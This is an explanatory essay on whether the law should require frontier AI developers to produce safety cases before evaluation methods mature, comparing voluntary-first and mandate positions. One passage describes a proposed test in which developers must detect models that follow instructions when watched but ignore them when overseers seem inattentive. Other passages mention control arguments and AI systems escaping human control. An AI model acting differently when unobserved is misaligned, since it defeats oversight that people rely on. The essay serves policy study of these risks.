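# Should safety cases for frontier AI be required by law before the science of evaluation is mature?

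## What a safety case is and what it means to require one

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear power stations, aircraft, railways and petrochemical plants. The practice formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before these industries took up safety cases, they mostly relied on design rules to assure safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how, after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people began to doubt that such rules made firms examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

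Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to extend safety cases to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable that exist. They worry that such systems could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or could act in ways their developers cannot control. The tests that would supply the evidence for a safety case are new, and experts disagree about how much they prove. This is why people dispute whether the law should require developers to write safety cases now or wait until the science of testing has matured. Even people who want a requirement now may want very different laws, because a requirement could mean anything from a duty to submit a document to a power to stop a release.

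### The four parts

Buhl and her co-authors, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a given harm. The arguments are claims that together imply the system meets the objectives. The evidence can be almost anything observable that supports a claim, including test results, mathematical models, expert judgement and records of how the company makes decisions. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who may use the system, with which safeguards and for how long.

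Unlike other methods, a safety case requires the developer to argue about outcomes. A developer can truthfully say that its product's design follows the standard, or that its testing process used the best available methods, and still have a dangerous system. The reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides whether to go ahead. Sometimes the same body reviews the case and makes the decision.

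Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, insist that a safety case accompanies a system from the first design decisions to its retirement. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and that passing its tests is only one part of the argument. They complain that most writing on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of release, when the developer looks for dangerous behaviour and reports that it found none. Buhl and colleagues do say that a developer should begin the case during training and keep updating it after release, though release is their main example. A law that applied only on release day would require much less than what a nuclear engineer means by a safety case.

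### A worked example

Buhl and colleagues sketched an example safety case for an imaginary system typical of its time. The system is a neural network with one trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developer first trained it on text from the web, which took 10^26 arithmetic operations, and then used human feedback to make it helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free account can use it online, but the model stays on the developer's servers. A second AI system monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff.

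The scope also includes something like an expiry date. A model can become more capable as users get better at prompting it and programmers write "scaffolding", software around the model that lets it use tools or work in steps. The imaginary developer therefore allows for one year of these expected gains and a stated amount of further training. Once actual improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

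The objective is to keep the system's probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 10^-7 per year, the level at which the developer considers the risk unacceptable. This means fewer than one such event, on average, in ten million years of operation. Objectives can take other forms. Some industries define a middle band in which the operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and makers of self-driving cars often aim to be at least as safe as a human driver.

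The sketch uses an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm. The developer breaks this claim into "red lines", each a dangerous capability, and offers evidence that the system has crossed none of them. The evidence consists of a report on how the developer identified the risks, the results of consulting experts on where the red lines should lie, the evaluation results and the script that produced them, a report by outside testers, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the system's abilities.

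The evaluations carry most of the weight. A capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do something dangerous, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how a developer gets from such a test to a conclusion about safety:

1. A red team, meaning people whose job is to attack the system, lists the ways in which users or the system itself could bring about the unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained them.
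2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a system would have to master before it could carry out any of those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has trained it specifically to perform them.
4. That extra training reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the system has.
5. The system will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, although it may learn and others may modify it.
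6. The red team is roughly as good at finding dangerous plans as the people and systems it stands in for.

Suppose the unacceptable outcome is that terrorists build a biological weapon, and one way they might do it is by asking a chatbot for detailed instructions. Nobody wants to test that directly, so Clymer and colleagues suggest using a set of questions about bioweapon development as a proxy. The safety argument then has three steps: the questions are a good proxy, a dangerous system would score above 50 per cent on them, and this system scores lower. Only the third step reports a test result. The first two are judgements about the test, and a critic can challenge each separately. If the system does succeed at the proxy task, the developer's argument fails immediately, but a low score may only mean that nobody asked in the right way.

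The objective determines how sure the developer has to be. Let *m* be the probability that the evaluations missed a dangerous capability, and *h* the yearly probability of the disaster if the system has that capability. The yearly risk is then at least *m* × *h*. If, for illustration, *m* is one in a hundred and *h* is one in a thousand, the risk is at least 10^-5, a hundred times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling with the same *h*, the developer would have to show that *m* is less than one in ten thousand. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like their sketch would be sound or sufficient, even for near-future systems. They expect early safety cases to have broader, qualitative objectives, or to use capability thresholds as a stand-in for measured risk.

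Clymer and colleagues distinguish three other kinds of argument and illustrate all four with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail, much as an AI system might be monitored or isolated. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is someone who does not steal. In a deference argument, a credible security chief vouches for the diamond's safety, a role that a trusted AI adviser might one day fill. Inability is the easiest of the four to argue today and can be a very strong argument for a weak system, but it stops working as systems become more capable. A system able to do half of the economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

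Few methods exist for the harder arguments that remain. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) wrote that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because the models of that time lacked the necessary abilities. It thought a full safety case was not yet possible for much more advanced models. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later paper by four AISI researchers including Buhl and Hilton, admits more generally that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, and so nobody can yet write "full and correct safety cases".

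### What a safety case is not

AI companies already publish several documents about safety, and it is easy to take one of them for a safety case.

A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company typically uses its framework to name the capabilities it fears, set a threshold for each, and promise further protections for any model that crosses one. A framework applies to a whole class of models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework*, for example, covers every model that meets the definitions in California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's AI Act.

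A developer can use its safety framework in a safety case by arguing that its new model crosses none of the framework's thresholds. With that argument alone, the developer shows only that it has kept its own commitments. Buhl and colleagues say it must also justify the framework and explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release in the way it intends.

A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes alongside a model, describing the model and its test results. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably already contain unstated inability arguments. A reader learns the model's score on a biology test, for example, but has to work out why that score should be reassuring. In a safety case, the developer must state the reason, which lets others challenge it. Checklists also leave reasoning out, since they record that staff carried out certain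 practices but not whether those practices are enough for the system in question. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest that the first safety cases could simply spell out the reasoning that companies now leave implicit in their cards and frameworks. If so, an early safety case might not take much more work than the paperwork a careful company already produces.

### Five things that "mandatory" can mean

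The demand that developers write safety cases comes in degrees, which differ mainly in what follows when a case is bad.

| Form of the demand | What the developer has to do | What follows if the case is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Public encouragement | Nothing | Criticism at most |
| A company's own commitment | Follow its own policy, which it may rewrite | Its own managers may hold the system back |
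| Filing duty | Give the regulator a safety case | The regulator knows, but cannot block release on that ground |
| Duty to satisfy a reviewer after release | Defend the case when a regulator, auditor or court examines it | Fines, damages or withdrawal from the market |
| Approval duty | Win acceptance of the case first | No release |

Governments can encourage safety cases fairly actively. Buhl and colleagues recommend that they secure voluntary commitments, fund research and set up a secure channel through which companies can send their cases, among other steps. In 2024, AISI set out to be a hub for research on sketches of safety cases. By then, Anthropic's policy had included "affirmative cases" in its outline of measures for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind's had listed a safety case, checked by a red team, as one of its levels of protection.

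Commitments of this second kind have since become more demanding. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also call for a second staff member to write a dissenting report against each case, and they give every senior reviewer a veto over the run. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and stated that a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. Inside the company this may work much like an approval duty,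 but the approving body belongs to the developer, which can change the rule.

The law first becomes involved when developers have a duty to file a safety case. Buhl and colleagues describe a version of this duty that applies when a developer deploys a frontier model and gives regulators no formal powers to penalise the developer or restrict deployment. A legislature could still punish a company that filed nothing, but a company that filed a poor case would face no penalty. Buhl and colleagues suggest that this duty could be a flexible interim measure. Regulators would get practice reviewing safety cases and see what the best developers currently do, which would help them write rules for less advanced systems. They would scale up their enforcement powers only if evidence emerged that future models pose serious risk.

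The suggestion addresses a real difficulty, which is that reviewers gain experience by reviewing, so a government that waits for competence before it asks for any safety cases may wait a long time. Other advice in the same paper seems to conflict with the suggestion. It advises decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and says regulators may want to delay using them until they can tell developers more clearly what they expect. A filing duty avoids most of this conflict, because a regulator can receive a document without relying on it. Its weakness is that it would not stop a release, even if the case alarmed every official who read it. Buhl and colleagues also do not name a test for the evidence that would trigger stronger powers, and choosing one would probably be the most contested decision in the arrangement.

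A duty to satisfy a reviewer after release has more force, though the developer may still release first at its own risk. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes enforcement that punishes past conduct, through fines, liability or removal from the market, from enforcement that looks ahead, such as a licence or compulsory insurance. A safety case can serve both. Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator could go back to a safety case to decide whether the developer had been negligent in deploying a model. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a case still holds and to revoke the developer's certification if new evidence undermines it.

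The approval duty is at the far end of the scale. Under this duty, which is common in the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, an operator cannot get a licence to build or run a facility until the regulator has accepted the safety case. A government could move along the scale in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines how this could work for training runs, which come before release. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and in time perhaps need the regulator's approval to start, as operators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

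### Principles and rules

How specific a duty is does not depend on how binding it is. Schuett and colleagues illustrate specificity with driving speeds. A limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, so everyone knows in advance what is forbidden, and a camera can enforce it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, so the driver must work out what speed is reasonable on a wet night, and an official must judge afterwards whether the driver got it right. For frontier AI, "reduce risk to an acceptable level" would be a principle, and "run this test before release" would be a rule.

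Rules are cheaper to enforce than principles and give companies more certainty. But to write a good rule, legislators have to know which behaviour is adequate, and a rule about a fast-moving technology soon needs revising. Rules can also lead firms to tick boxes or look for loopholes; Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. Legislators can write a principle without knowing the right methods. Developers, who know most about their systems, then have to find those methods, and the regulator has to make costly case-by-case judgements. Most regimes fall between the two, and the statute, the regulator's guidance and voluntary industry standards can each be more or less rule-based.

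Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start with high-level principles for frontier AI, closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise, adding more rules as knowledge grows. They say this approach assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices even though their incentives do not match the public interest. They acknowledge that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules from the start.

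A duty to produce a safety case mixes the two types. A clerk can check whether a developer has filed the document, but deciding whether its argument succeeds takes judgement, and the legislator has not specified which tests the developer should run. Many people favour safety cases for a technology whose methods are still changing because they allow this freedom, though there is some disagreement about how long it should last. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases to discover good practice at the frontier and then turn it into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Clymer and colleagues want to turn guidelines for judging safety cases into "hard standards" as far as possible, since holistic judgement may lack objectivity. Their model is an aviation standard that requires a navigation system to fix an aircraft's position to within ten nautical miles with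 a stated reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that this misunderstands safety cases, which belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves the means open.

The objection is strong against a rule that replaces the argument, because the developer could then comply without explaining why its system is safe, but it is weaker against a rule that forms part of the argument. Clymer and colleagues ask regulators to keep explicit the link between each hard standard and the reasoning behind it, and a regulator could require a particular test and still demand that the developer explain what the result proves. How strictly a regulator enforces its requirements does not determine whether it relies on detailed rules or on the developer's argument. Nuclear plants in the United States need a licence, for example, and the regulator has traditionally decided whether to grant one by applying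 detailed rules, although it has moved towards principles over time.

### A statute that leaves adequacy open

Suppose a law required developers to produce a safety case before releasing a frontier AI system, but set no threshold, named no test and did not define success. A California bill proposed something similar in early 2024. It would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". Clymer and colleagues called such requirements nebulous, and wrote their paper largely to work out what might satisfy them.

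The requirement would still have some content, because not every document counts as a safety case. Without taking a view on how much risk is too much, a regulator could reject a set of test scores with no argument, a document that shows the developer followed its own framework but never defends that framework, or one that doesn't state the conditions under which its conclusion holds.

A statute that requires a safety case but sets no ceiling on risk allows two developers to submit competent cases with very different objectives. Buhl and colleagues used a ceiling of 10^-7 a year for an event with 1,000 deaths. In defining a safety case the same year, Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe during a period of deployment, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Both figures are illustrations,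 and the harms are not quite the same, but if the period is one year, the second ceiling is ten thousand times higher than the first.

Someone will set the limit on acceptable risk, and the type of duty determines who and when. Under a filing duty, the limit can stay unset for a while with little harm, as the regulator collects cases that are hard to compare and learns from them what a workable standard might look like. If review comes after release, a court or an auditor sets the standard in hindsight, and the developer learns what it was only after being found to have missed it. Under an approval duty, the regulator has to choose a limit, openly or not, the first time it approves a case. Regulators in other industries usually set the objectives themselves, and the British nuclear regulator publishes the principles it uses to assess safety. A legislature that wants an approval duty for frontier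 AI could tell its regulator to do the same before the first case arrives. Otherwise, the first developer to file proposes the limit, and an official with no published standard has to find grounds for refusing it.

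## The two positions of 2024, set out premise by premise

In 2024 there was no established method for writing a safety case for a frontier AI system, and regulators had little experience of judging one. Most people who wrote about regulating frontier AI accepted this but disagreed about when the law should require safety cases. Some favoured a voluntary-first path, in which developers write safety cases by choice until methods and reviewers are ready, and the law then requires them. Others favoured an immediate mandate, which would require safety cases by law without waiting for the methods to mature. Few defended either position in full, and some supplied premises for both.

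### The argument for starting voluntarily

Set out step by step, the voluntary-first argument is:

1. Nobody has settled how to write a frontier safety case, or how much assurance the available tests provide.
2. Regulators therefore cannot yet tell developers what an adequate case looks like, or reliably recognise one.
3. A decision-maker who relies on weak cases gets false assurance.
4. Developers improve the methods by writing cases and reviewers learn by reviewing them, and neither needs a law in order to begin.
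5. So developers should write safety cases voluntarily now, and the law should require them later.

Buhl and colleagues came closest to making this argument, in October 2024, but did not draw its conclusion. They give three reasons for thinking the methods are unsettled. First, safety cases for frontier AI are new. Second, the systems are opaque and have an open-ended range of uses, so many familiar ways of assessing risk are hard to apply. Third, experts already disagree about how much assurance existing techniques give, and Buhl and colleagues expect this disagreement to grow as systems become more capable. They warn that if nobody addresses these problems, it may be inadvisable to use safety cases at all, because the conclusions could be unreliable or biased and people could trust them too much.

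Buhl and colleagues are more cautious about regulators, who "may also want to delay" using safety cases until they can make their expectations clearer. But Buhl and colleagues also say that any standards will need repeated updating, so they do not expect a final version that regulators could wait for. They advise developers to start at once, however, because writing safety cases "will likely be essential to make progress on methodology".

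The paper's recommendations follow the same division. Developers should produce safety cases for their next generation of systems, and commit not to deploy later generations until a case has passed internal review. They could consider extending that commitment to the next generation, since nobody knows how capable or risky it will be. They should build the staff and procedures to write and review cases, begin each case when they plan a training run, share it with governments, and work with the rest of the industry on good practice.

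Governments should encourage companies to do this and make it cheaper, for example by funding case studies and templates, which are reusable outlines of the claims and evidence a case should contain. They should also help independent auditors and testers establish themselves. Finally, they should "consider" using safety cases to assess whether developers comply with existing or future safety requirements. This mild recommendation is the only one that comes close to compulsion.

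Buhl and colleagues say this use is more likely to be appropriate if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, basic best practices for safety cases exist, and the regulator has the capacity and expertise to review them effectively. They offer these conditions as examples of what to weigh, not as a strict test. The conditions partly conflict. Rapid progress makes detailed rules go out of date, which is a reason to prefer safety cases, but it also leaves less time to establish good practice and train reviewers. A government could easily face fast-moving technology with neither in place. In that case, Buhl and colleagues suggest starting modestly, such as with a filing duty or a provisional review body that at first only gives advice and later gains the power to decide.

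Buhl and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a developer might fail to produce a convincing safety case. The first is that there may be no agreed method for showing that the system is safe, in which case they advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases yet. The second is that the system may have dangerous capabilities that no available safeguard reliably contains. They see no reason to delay relying on safety cases in that situation, because they think a sufficiently advanced system should not be deployed until someone can write an adequate case for it. They concede that a developer might in theory have good grounds for confidence that it cannot write down, but they find this hard to imagine in practice.

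So for the most dangerous systems, Buhl and colleagues want much the same outcome as people who favour a mandate. But the distinction may be hard to apply. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99 per cent of harmful requests in testing, and the reviewer is not persuaded. The reviewer may be unable to tell from the document alone whether the test or the safeguard is at fault.

### Learning by doing

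Holden Karnofsky, who wrote several papers on AI risk for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024, also believed that practice would improve the methods. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) describes the idea behind many company safety frameworks. In an if-then commitment, a company commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying deployment if it needs to. The paper argues that a company can do this without agreeing that major risks are imminent, since it only has to agree about what it would do if they came. Karnofsky counted three companies with relatively detailed frameworks (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and sixteen that had announced they would have one by early 2025. Transformer, a publication about AI, presented the idea as a middle way between waiting for evidence of harm and regulating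 in anticipation of it.

Karnofsky thought that a mature framework would come sooner if more people took an interest in these commitments. That December, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he went further and argued that the best hope of reducing risk fast enough may be for companies to develop risk management the way they develop AI products, releasing it early and then improving it.

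The comparison is imperfect. A company that releases a flawed product usually hears about it from its users within days, but an overconfident assessment of a rare catastrophe looks just like a sound one unless the catastrophe happens. Developers can still learn by writing safety cases, but mostly from critics who read the cases closely and say what is wrong with them. A developer that writes its cases privately, for sympathetic colleagues, might write many of them and improve very little.

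Karnofsky supported learning by doing without opposing legislation. He observed that most discussions up to mid-2024 concerned voluntary commitments, but he treated the if-then commitment as a general framework that could also be mandatory.

Anthropic is difficult to place for a similar reason. It had its own voluntary framework, yet in August 2024 Anthropic (2024) told California's governor that the benefits of the amended SB 1047, an AI safety bill, "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. In October, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called for legislation in general. It pointed to a test of real software problems on which the best result it listed had risen from 1.96 per cent to 49 per cent in a year, and reported that current models could already help with a broad range of cyberattack-related tasks. Such rapid progress is a reason for urgency, but a legislator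 can't infer from it whether anyone could write or judge a sound safety case. According to Plushcap's summary of the paper, the principles Anthropic proposed for a law included transparency, incentives for better safety and security practices, and simplicity.

Looking back on 2023 and 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. But he also said that the effects of a technology are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. People who worried more about poorly informed regulation tended to favour the voluntary-first path, while those who worried more about acting too late tended to favour a mandate.

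### The argument for an immediate mandate

The argument for a mandate also has four premises:

1. Frontier AI systems may soon be able to cause catastrophic and perhaps irreversible harm.
2. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so without a law they will do too little about safety.
3. Tests can miss dangers and governments may be unable to find them unaided, so whoever creates the risk should have to show that it is acceptable.
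4. If the law waits for mature methods, dangerous systems may arrive first.
5. So the law should require safety cases now, although the methods are immature.

Schuett and colleagues explain most fully why developers' own efforts would fall short. Market incentives will probably push companies to underinvest in safety. Frontier AI also harms people who neither make it nor buy it, and compensation for some of those harms could exceed what a developer is able to pay, so the threat of lawsuits is a limited deterrent. Finally, they argue that if these systems are going to transform society, elected governments ought to have a say in how companies develop and deploy them, even if every developer were careful.

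In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) focus mainly on the burden of proof. The title is their name for the principle that a developer must present positive evidence of safety, not just a lack of clear evidence of danger. They take the principle from industries such as nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. Under their proposal, a regulator would list the kinds of large-scale risk it cares about and set a ceiling for each. The developer would have to show that its activities keep each risk below its ceiling.

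They suggest illustrative figures of 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. They give no time period, so these figures are not directly comparable with the yearly ceiling of 10^-7 in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. A regulator who adopted such figures would have to specify whether they are the risk allowed to a developer per year, per model or for the whole company.

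The developer could offer technical evidence about what the model does, what happens inside it, and how the developer built it. Wasil and colleagues describe tests that a regulator might use for each kind of evidence. In one, the developer receives perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which have learned to follow instructions when someone is watching and to ignore them when the overseer seems inattentive. All the models behave identically on the test inputs, so the developer has to identify the deceptive ones from their internal workings alone, and has to do so repeatedly in different settings. A developer that passed would have some reason to trust its tools when they indicated that its own model was honest. The case would also cover how the company is run, including its protection against theft of the model, its safety culture and its plans for emergencies.

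Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that little of this evidence existed. They say that models were highly vulnerable to users who tried to make them misbehave. Research on the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately, and there were few formal proofs of safety for frontier systems. A regulator who demanded all this evidence from the developer of a highly capable system in 2024 would probably have received nothing adequate. A duty to win approval before release would then have protected the public by keeping the system from being released. However, Wasil and colleagues do not set a date for their requirement or say that existing systems would fail it.

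Wasil and colleagues are clearer that voluntary standards are not enough. NIST, the American standards agency, had published a voluntary risk management framework for AI that did not say how much risk is acceptable. They praise it for giving people a common vocabulary and preparing the way for voluntary commitments, but do not accept it as a substitute for binding regulation.

The best-known case for a mandate is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. In it, a group of 25 that included two of the founders of modern AI research called for mandatory risk assessments with enforceable consequences. They argue that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that governments may not be able to build up the necessary expertise quickly. They conclude that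 developers should therefore carry the burden of showing that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. David Krueger, an AI researcher at Cambridge, co-wrote this paper, *Affirmative safety* and the *Safety Cases* paper by Clymer and colleagues, so the three endorsements are not wholly independent.

Governments' ignorance is also a premise of the voluntary-first argument, but there it is a reason to wait. Bengio and colleagues would shift work to the developer, but the government would still have to set risk thresholds, write down best practices, employ experts and outside auditors to assess the cases, test models independently, and hold developers liable if their safety claims proved false. A government that lacked expertise could hire people to do some of this, but it would still need to know enough to choose them well and understand their disagreements.

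Bengio and colleagues also answer the complaint that a mandate would be premature. They think that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They want requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so that legislators who disagree about the pace of progress can still agree on a law. A duty to write safety cases already works a little like this, since it is easier to show that a less capable system is safe. The triggers could fail, however, because someone has to notice that a model has reached the threshold, and the group says that current tests can miss this.

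Bengio and colleagues want governments to legislate as fast as they can and, until regulation is complete, want companies to make detailed if-then commitments that independent people can scrutinise. Regulators could then draw on the best of these commitments when they set standards for everyone. The voluntary-first path also relies on company commitments, but on that path legislators wait until companies' experience has shown them what to require.

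### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues accept the voluntary-first premise that the methods are immature, but they still want a legal duty at once. In July 2024 they proposed starting with binding principles, having regulators and independent third parties oversee developers closely, and adding specific rules as knowledge grows.

They would allow a few specific rules from the start, such as which categories of information developers must report. Otherwise they warn against being too specific too soon, including in voluntary standards, because an industry body can also write down the wrong practice. They would limit this intensive oversight to companies that develop frontier systems and treat the great majority of AI systems more lightly.

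Schuett and colleagues include safety cases in their plan as a way to keep regulators informed. They tentatively suggest that developers could have to hand over a safety case ahead of each frontier release, and that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. They do not say that deployment should wait until the regulator accepts the case, so this could be only a duty to file. But they also want regulators to have the power to correct practices that violate the principles, with considerable discretion in using it, so a regulator might still intervene after receiving an alarming case.

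They rest these recommendations on seven assumptions, most of which Buhl and colleagues share.

| Assumption | What Schuett and colleagues conclude from it | Where Buhl and colleagues stand |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly | The law should be adaptable, tie safety measures to risk assessments and give regulators discretion | Agree |
| Many safety practices are new | Prescribing particular practices now is unlikely to make risk acceptable without also curtailing good uses | Agree, but think regulators may also want to delay using safety cases |
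| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Principles give them a reason to look for better methods, while fixed rules do not | Agree |
| Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Someone must oversee them closely, but it is unclear whether this favours principles or rules | Unsure whether rules or safety cases are easier to game |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Developers should do the work of finding adequate practices, while regulators learn from them | Agree, and add that some knowledge is hard to pass on |
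| Regulators are better at assessing practices than at writing detailed rules | Principles are more workable than rules | Less confident, since review takes skill, money and subjective judgement |
| Frontier developers can handle legal uncertainty | A few very rich companies can live with a vague duty | Agree that the costs seem bearable |

Schuett and colleagues describe a rules-heavy alternative in which legislators might specify which training procedures are allowed, list capabilities that no model may have, or limit the computing power used to train a model. This approach would make sense if adequate safety measures already existed and legislators could describe them, if universities or others could invent new measures as well as the companies do, and if legal certainty were a major goal. Schuett and colleagues did not think these conditions held in 2024.

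The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can assess a safety case. Schuett and colleagues say that regulators "already have or will soon have some of the expertise" to do so, that they can ask independent experts for help, and that judging practices is much easier than specifying them. Judging is often easier, as when a reader spots the flaw in a proof they could never have written. But a safety case can also fail because it leaves out a danger, and a reviewer can notice the omission only by thinking of the danger independently. That takes much of the developer's knowledge, which Schuett and colleagues themselves assume regulators lack.

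Buhl and colleagues consider the quality of the reviewer one of the most important factors in whether safety cases work. They point to other industries, where safety cases have suffered from errors and from confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports an existing belief. They recommend building review capacity and suggest that a third party could write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator to read alongside the developer's case. But they do not make an expert review body a precondition for using safety cases, because officials acquire expertise partly by reviewing them.

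Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and Leonie Koessler wrote both papers, with two other co-authors each time, and the July paper cites the October one as forthcoming. Both teams want developers to explain why their systems are safe enough, want regulators to learn from those explanations, and expect precise rules to replace some of the discretion later. They differ over what the law may require until then. Under the July proposal, developers have a binding duty to keep risk acceptable, and the regulator can correct them from the outset. The October proposal relies on commitments that developers make with the government's encouragement, and treats a legal requirement as something to consider.

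The papers also address different questions, which explains part of the gap between their positions. Schuett and colleagues ask how specific a law on frontier AI should be, and largely assume there will be one. Buhl and colleagues ask whether safety cases are ready for use. One can believe both that the law should impose a general duty now and that regulators should not yet depend on safety cases to enforce it, and some of the people who worked on both papers may have believed this.

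### Where the positions part

Both sides accept that evaluations are weak, so that weakness cannot settle the dispute. If tests often miss dangerous capabilities, a regulator has less reason to trust a safety case built on them, and the public has less reason to trust a developer that releases its system without one. Choosing a policy also requires a view about who should bear the burden of this uncertainty. Wasil and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, place it on the developer. Someone who thinks that current systems are likely to do little harm, or that delay would forfeit large benefits, may prefer the public to bear some of it for now.

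The voluntary-first argument also depends on the unstated premise that officials and the public will in practice trust any safety case the law demands, whatever warnings come with it. Immature methods and the risk of false assurance are good reasons for an official not to base a decision on a safety case, but without this premise they do not show that a legislature should refrain from requiring one. The premise is quite plausible, and it would be a reason to design the duty with care, but Buhl and colleagues do not try to prove it. Their suggestion of a filing duty depends on a regulator being able to read safety cases for some time without relying on them.

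People also disagreed about what voluntary practice would achieve. Companies that volunteer are likely to be the more careful ones, so methods might improve while the riskiest developer wrote no safety case at all. Those that do volunteer don't have to show their work to anyone who will criticise it. A law could fix both problems by requiring every developer to submit a safety case to a regulator for review. But a company may reveal less about its doubts when it writes under legal threat than when it writes for its own use, in which case the regulator would learn less from each safety case. Nobody in 2024 had the evidence to say which effect would be larger. Starting with voluntary practice also depends on legislators acting once the methods have matured, and an industry used to voluntary arrangements could argue against a law.

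The claim that premature preparation does little harm needs the most care, because its truth depends on the kind of law. A government that trains reviewers and collects safety cases for systems that turn out to be harmless has wasted some money and the developers' time. But if it approves a dangerous system on the strength of a poor case, it has made matters worse, because the developer can now point to official approval. Bengio and colleagues have good grounds for the claim when preparation means training reviewers and collecting cases. Approving systems would do little harm only if reviewers rejected bad cases, so the argument again depends on whether they can recognise them.

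With a filing duty, most of the disagreement is about how much the regulator would learn and how far people would mistake its silence for approval. An approval duty is much harder to reconcile with the premises of the voluntary-first argument. A regulator that must rule on each safety case before release, but cannot tell a good one from a bad one, may keep safe and useful systems off the market for years if it refuses when unsure. If it approves them instead, it gives the developer's own judgement the force of law.

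## How far capability evaluations can support a safety case

Most safety cases that developers could write today would use an inability argument, so they would depend on capability evaluations. People who call those evaluations immature can mean that results vary from one run to the next, that results are consistently too low, or that nobody has a valid test for the danger. Whether immaturity counts against requiring safety cases by law depends on which of these problems applies and how much certainty the law requires.

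### What a mature science would supply

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, gave an early description of maturity in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), which compares evaluation with aviation. In the early 1900s, aviators had few agreed standards and mostly wanted their planes to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, the industry and its overseers came to share basic norms. After about 1960, statistical analysis began to back the safety standards, and regulators enforced more detailed rules. Apollo Research calls a field at this last stage "ready for law" because people agree on the techniques and know what follows from any result.

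Aviation also shows that law can arrive before a field is mature. Apollo Research cites the American Air Commerce Act of 1926, which came more than thirty years before the period Apollo treats as mature. "Ready for law" makes most sense as a standard for laws that attach fixed consequences to test results, and a duty to file a safety case need not do that.

A developer with an inability argument would need four things from a mature science: valid tests, known error rates, reproducible results and strong elicitation.

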